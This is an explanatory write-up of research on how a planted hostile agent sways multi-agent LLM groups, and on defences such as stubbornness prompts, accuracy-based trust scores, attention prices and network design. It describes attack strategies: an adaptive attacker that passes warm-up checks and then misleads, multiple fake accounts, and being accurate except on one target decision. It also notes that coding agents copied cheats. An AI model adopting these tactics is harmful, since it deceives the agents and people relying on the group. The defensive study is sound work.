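Adding honest agents can dilute an attacker's influence, but it works poorly against a hostile hub. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a hub has more than half the influence once peer pull exceeds a threshold. That threshold is 0.4 in a group of six and never rises above 0.5, however many leaves join. In the Werewolf experiments by Liu and colleagues, who proposed the realised-influence model, villagers under narrow attention never identified the werewolf at any of five group sizes from 6 to 16. Extra agents also take more computation, and copies of one model may share the same mistakes.

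Making agents hold to their own evidence lowers the peer pull directly. The tester in the release team has a stubbornness of 0.2 and a peer pull of 0.67. If its stubbornness doubles to 0.4, its peer pull and a hostile hub's share of its final opinion both fall to 0.43.

Making agents more stubborn also makes it harder for honest agents to agree. In a fully connected group where every agent resembles the tester, two agents that start 90 percentage points apart end 30 points apart at the original stubbornness and 51 points apart at the higher level. An honest agent that is stubborn and wrong also gains influence over the others.

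A developer can make agents harder to sway by telling them to check a claim before accepting it, or by having them rely on a trusted database. The database is probably the better choice, because agents can use it to reject false claims without also rejecting true ones. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* tested only prompts. Telling honest agents to be more persuasive protected them most consistently, and telling them to be both persuasive and stubborn gave the strongest protection overall. Ministral 3 14B, the smallest model tested, remained highly vulnerable, perhaps because it didn't reliably follow these instructions.

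### Trust based on past answers

A developer can instead lower the others' trust in agents that have often been wrong. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* tested this by occasionally giving the group questions with known answers. Software scored the answer each agent gave before reading any messages, then displayed the resulting trust score beside that agent's messages. Agents were prompted to follow the answer with the most trusted support, even if a majority favored another.

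The *warm-up* version sets each agent's trust to the square of its accuracy on ten practice questions and then keeps it constant. An accuracy of 80% gives a trust of 0.64, and 40% gives 0.16. The *random-check* version starts every agent's trust at 0.5 and updates it using a random 20% of the real questions. A combined version does both.

The researchers also tested an adaptive attacker that knew about the warm-up and answered it correctly before starting to mislead the group. The table gives the percentage of honest agents that an attacker turned from a right answer to a wrong one, averaged over the attacker's three possible positions.

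| Model | No defence | Random checks | Warm-up | Warm-up, adaptive attacker | Combined, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |
| Average | 22% | 12% | 7% | 73% | 22% |

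The warm-up cut the ordinary attacker's average success rate by about two thirds. Against the adaptive attacker, it was far worse than no defence, because the prompts told honest agents to follow an attacker that had earned their trust. The combined version undid most of this damage but was still no better on average than having no trust scores, as it helped two models and hurt three.

The paper calls this an effective countermeasure, which is true only compared with the fixed scores. The test was a worst case, since a real attacker might not recognise the practice questions. Random checks may be safer because they have no warm-up to exploit, but the researchers did not report how well these checks worked against an adaptive attacker.

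Random checks score only first answers, so an attacker could start with the right answer and argue for a wrong one later. It could also be accurate about everything except the one decision it wants to change. The method also needs test questions that resemble the real ones and have known answers, and many tasks have none.

Trust scores may also do little for a leaf whose hub is hostile, because the leaf has no other source. A language model might still discount a message with a low score beside it, but the averages in the table don't show whether it does.

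### A price on attention

Liu and colleagues proposed a rule that needs no known answers. It discounts any source that takes up too much of the group's attention, whether or not the source is right. Each source $j$ has a price, $y_j$, which starts at one. When software decides how much weight reader $i$ should give each source, it divides the usual weights by the prices and rescales them to sum to one:

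$$C_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij}^{1/\beta}/y_j}{\sum_k s_{ik}^{1/\beta}/y_k}.$$

It then multiplies each source's price by the total attention that source received:

$$y_j \leftarrow y_j\sum_i C_{ij}.$$

Suppose agents A, B and C each put a weight of 0.8 on A and 0.1 each on B and C, counting themselves as sources. A receives 2.4 in total attention, while B and C receive 0.3 each. In the next round, every agent divides its weight on each source by the attention that source received. This gives $0.8/2.4$ for A and $0.1/0.3$ for each of the others, so all three sources now have a weight of one third. One update is enough here because the agents started with identical weights. If their weights had differed, it might have taken several.

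If every source receives the same total attention, and all agents are equally attached to their first opinions, each starting opinion has the same influence on the group's average. A planted agent that never changes its mind breaks the second condition, so equal attention limits its influence but doesn't reduce it to an equal share.

In the main test, which used narrow attention, the software updated the prices once per round of discussion. Accuracy rose from 10% to 61% on HiddenBench, with 24 agents and a planted wrong answer at the hub, but only from 5% to 18% on Werewolf, with 16 agents. Updating the prices until they settled in every round would have raised the Werewolf figure to 24%.

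Liu and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on Werewolf to its shorter discussions, but that can't be the whole explanation, since even fully settled prices gave only 24%. Villagers were right only 16% of the time when the werewolf made no false accusation, so the rule seems to have removed most of the harm from the accusation. The remaining problem was missing clues. The rule equalises how much attention each source receives, not how many sources each agent reads. If every agent read just one other and no two chose the same source, the totals would still be equal. Wide attention, which lets agents read most of the others, gave 59%.

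Equalising can also hurt when attention is already wide. The next table shows accuracy without and then with the rule, when each round has several price updates and a hostile agent is at the hub.

| Test | Narrow attention | Wide attention |
|---|---|---|
| HiddenBench, Qwen2.5 7B | 8% → 67% | 73% → 60% |
| HiddenBench, Llama 3.1 8B | 2% → 38% | 27% → 39% |
| Werewolf, six agents, Qwen2.5 7B | 0% → 55% | 87% → 48% |

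With only one update per round, the loss under wide attention nearly disappeared in the larger Werewolf groups (58.5% to 57.5%). A developer could therefore use small updates, or apply prices only when one source receives far more attention than the rest. The software already calculates the total attention each source receives.

The rule works only where software controls which messages enter each agent's prompt. It also gives every account its own share, so an attacker could gain influence by running several accounts.

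### Who observes whom

A developer who can't control how agents weigh messages may still be able to choose what the agents see. In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) tested this with ten identical agents running on Qwen2.5 7B. The agents played six games for 20 rounds each. They exchanged no messages and normally saw only their own history and an anonymous summary of the group's last result. The researchers then added links that let one agent see another's past actions.

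In the public-goods game, each agent has 20 tokens a round and can put any number of them into a shared pool. The pool grows fivefold and the ten agents split it equally, so each contributed token returns 5 to the group but only 0.5 to the agent that contributed it. In a second version, the pool pays nothing until total contributions reach a threshold. In the bar game, agents who go out earn a high payoff unless at least 70% of the agents go. In the exploration game, an agent can pay to try an unknown option that turns out to be better for everyone.

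The table gives the group's total payoff, with later rounds counting slightly less. The networks in the last two columns each have 40 of the 90 possible links. The hub network has a few very well-connected agents, and the barbell network has two tight clusters joined by a bridge.

| Game | No links | All 90 links | Hub | Barbell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 9,299 | 5,514 | 8,870 | 6,189 |
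| Public goods with threshold | 3,628 | 2,793 | 3,567 | 3,110 |
| Bar | 192 | 125 | 163 | 110 |
| Exploration | 1,823 | 2,031 | 2,007 | 1,976 |

Seeing more helped in the exploration game, where copying a successful agent is good for the group. It also helped in a game where agents had to make their guesses add up to a hidden number. Seeing more made things worse in the first three games in the table, where each agent is tempted to do what is bad for the group. In the public-goods game, agents copied one another's low contributions.

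The barbell was the worst of four arrangements in all three of those games, doing 13–33% worse than the best. Ilami and Heydari suggest that bad habits became entrenched within each cluster, although the network was too small to distinguish that explanation from others. The hub network did best in all three games, but in the public-goods game its lead over a network with equal links was well within the noise.

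No agent in the study was hostile, so these results don't show that hubs are safe, and they don't settle the case against clusters. Dividing the group can't contain bad behaviour that arises everywhere, but it might contain a single planted agent. Testing this would require repeating the games with one agent that always contributes nothing, placed first at a hub and then inside a cluster.

The finding that agents tend to copy behaviour they can see, even without argument, does carry over. In five of the six games, agents moved towards what visible peers had done, and more strongly than towards what hidden peers had done. The exception was the bar game, where agents do better by avoiding the crowd. The coding agents studied by Vaid also copied cheats from a shared record. A developer could therefore hide work until someone has checked it, while still sharing the facts that other agents need.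 The evidence for any particular arrangement is thin, since it comes from one small model and twelve runs per condition.

### When some agents know more

The main objection to equal influence is that it wastes expertise. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. On five difficult benchmarks, using teams of different models, the teams fell 6.3–41.1% short of their best member. (If the best member scores 80% and the team 60%, the shortfall is 25%.)

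The teams did worse than the expert alone, even when the prompt named the expert. On the benchmarks, the expert was whichever agent did best on that particular question, which a developer would rarely know in advance, so the figures may overstate what a real team could gain. But in another task, teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a shipwreck, and one agent had the coast guard's reasoning about every item. The team still did substantially worse than that agent alone. Naming the expert helped only modestly. The agents mostly negotiated a compromise between expert and inexpert views instead of deferring to the expert. Larger teams did worse, which is another drawback of adding agents.

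The averaging model shows how much weight an expert should have. If agents make independent errors, the most accurate average weights each agent in inverse proportion to the variance of its error. Suppose an expert has a typical error of 1 and four other agents each have a typical error of 3. The variances are 1 and 9, so the expert should get 9/13 of the weight, or 69%, and the others 1/13 each. The effective number of agents is then only about two, even though this weighting is the most accurate one.

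An attacker would have good reason to capture that expert. The table shows the group's typical error when all agents are honest, and how far a captured expert could move the group's answer by reporting a value off by 10.

| Expert's weight | Typical error, all honest | Shift if captured |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (equal) | 1.22 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 0.98 | 4.0 |
| 69% | 0.83 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 10.0 |

Equal influence does worse here than asking the expert alone. Giving the expert a weight of 40% is about as accurate as asking the expert alone, and it reduces the possible damage by more than half. If only the expert might be captured, giving it a weight of 69% produces a lower average squared error than equal weights when the chance of capture is below about 1.8%. This threshold would be higher if a captured expert had to stay closer to the truth to avoid detection.

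Liu and colleagues prove that the price rule can steer influence towards any chosen set of shares, including those that give the most accurate results, although their experiments used only equal shares. The developer still has to know how reliable each agent is.

Concentration can also help with coordination, where agents need compatible choices more than they need one another's facts. In the graph-colouring test, groups of 32 with a single stronger agent had 17.2 conflicts left when that agent was at the hub and 23.3 when it was at the edge. Equalising attention didn't remove the benefit of a good position. In groups of 16 with the two stronger agents at the hubs, equalising attention reduced conflicts from 9.3 to 7.6.

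A developer can find out which case applies by giving the group questions with known answers and comparing its results with those of each member working alone. If one member regularly beats the group on a certain kind of question, it should have more weight on those questions. If the group beats every member, as it should when each holds a different clue, concentrating influence would probably lose information. The developer should then repeat the test with the most influential agent arguing for wrong answers, because a dishonest agent in that position may lower the group's score by far more than the few points the design gains when everyone is honest.

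This second test matters because the way a group behaves when all its members are honest can be a misleading guide to how it behaves under attack. Pappu and colleagues found that their teams lost little accuracy when one member tried to sabotage them. They suggest that the teams' tendency to compromise helps them resist manipulation, though it also keeps them from making full use of their experts. But every agent in those teams could hear all the others, and the saboteur had no special expertise. Teaching a team to defer to its expert would weaken that protection if an attacker controlled the expert, the agent an attacker would gain most from controlling.
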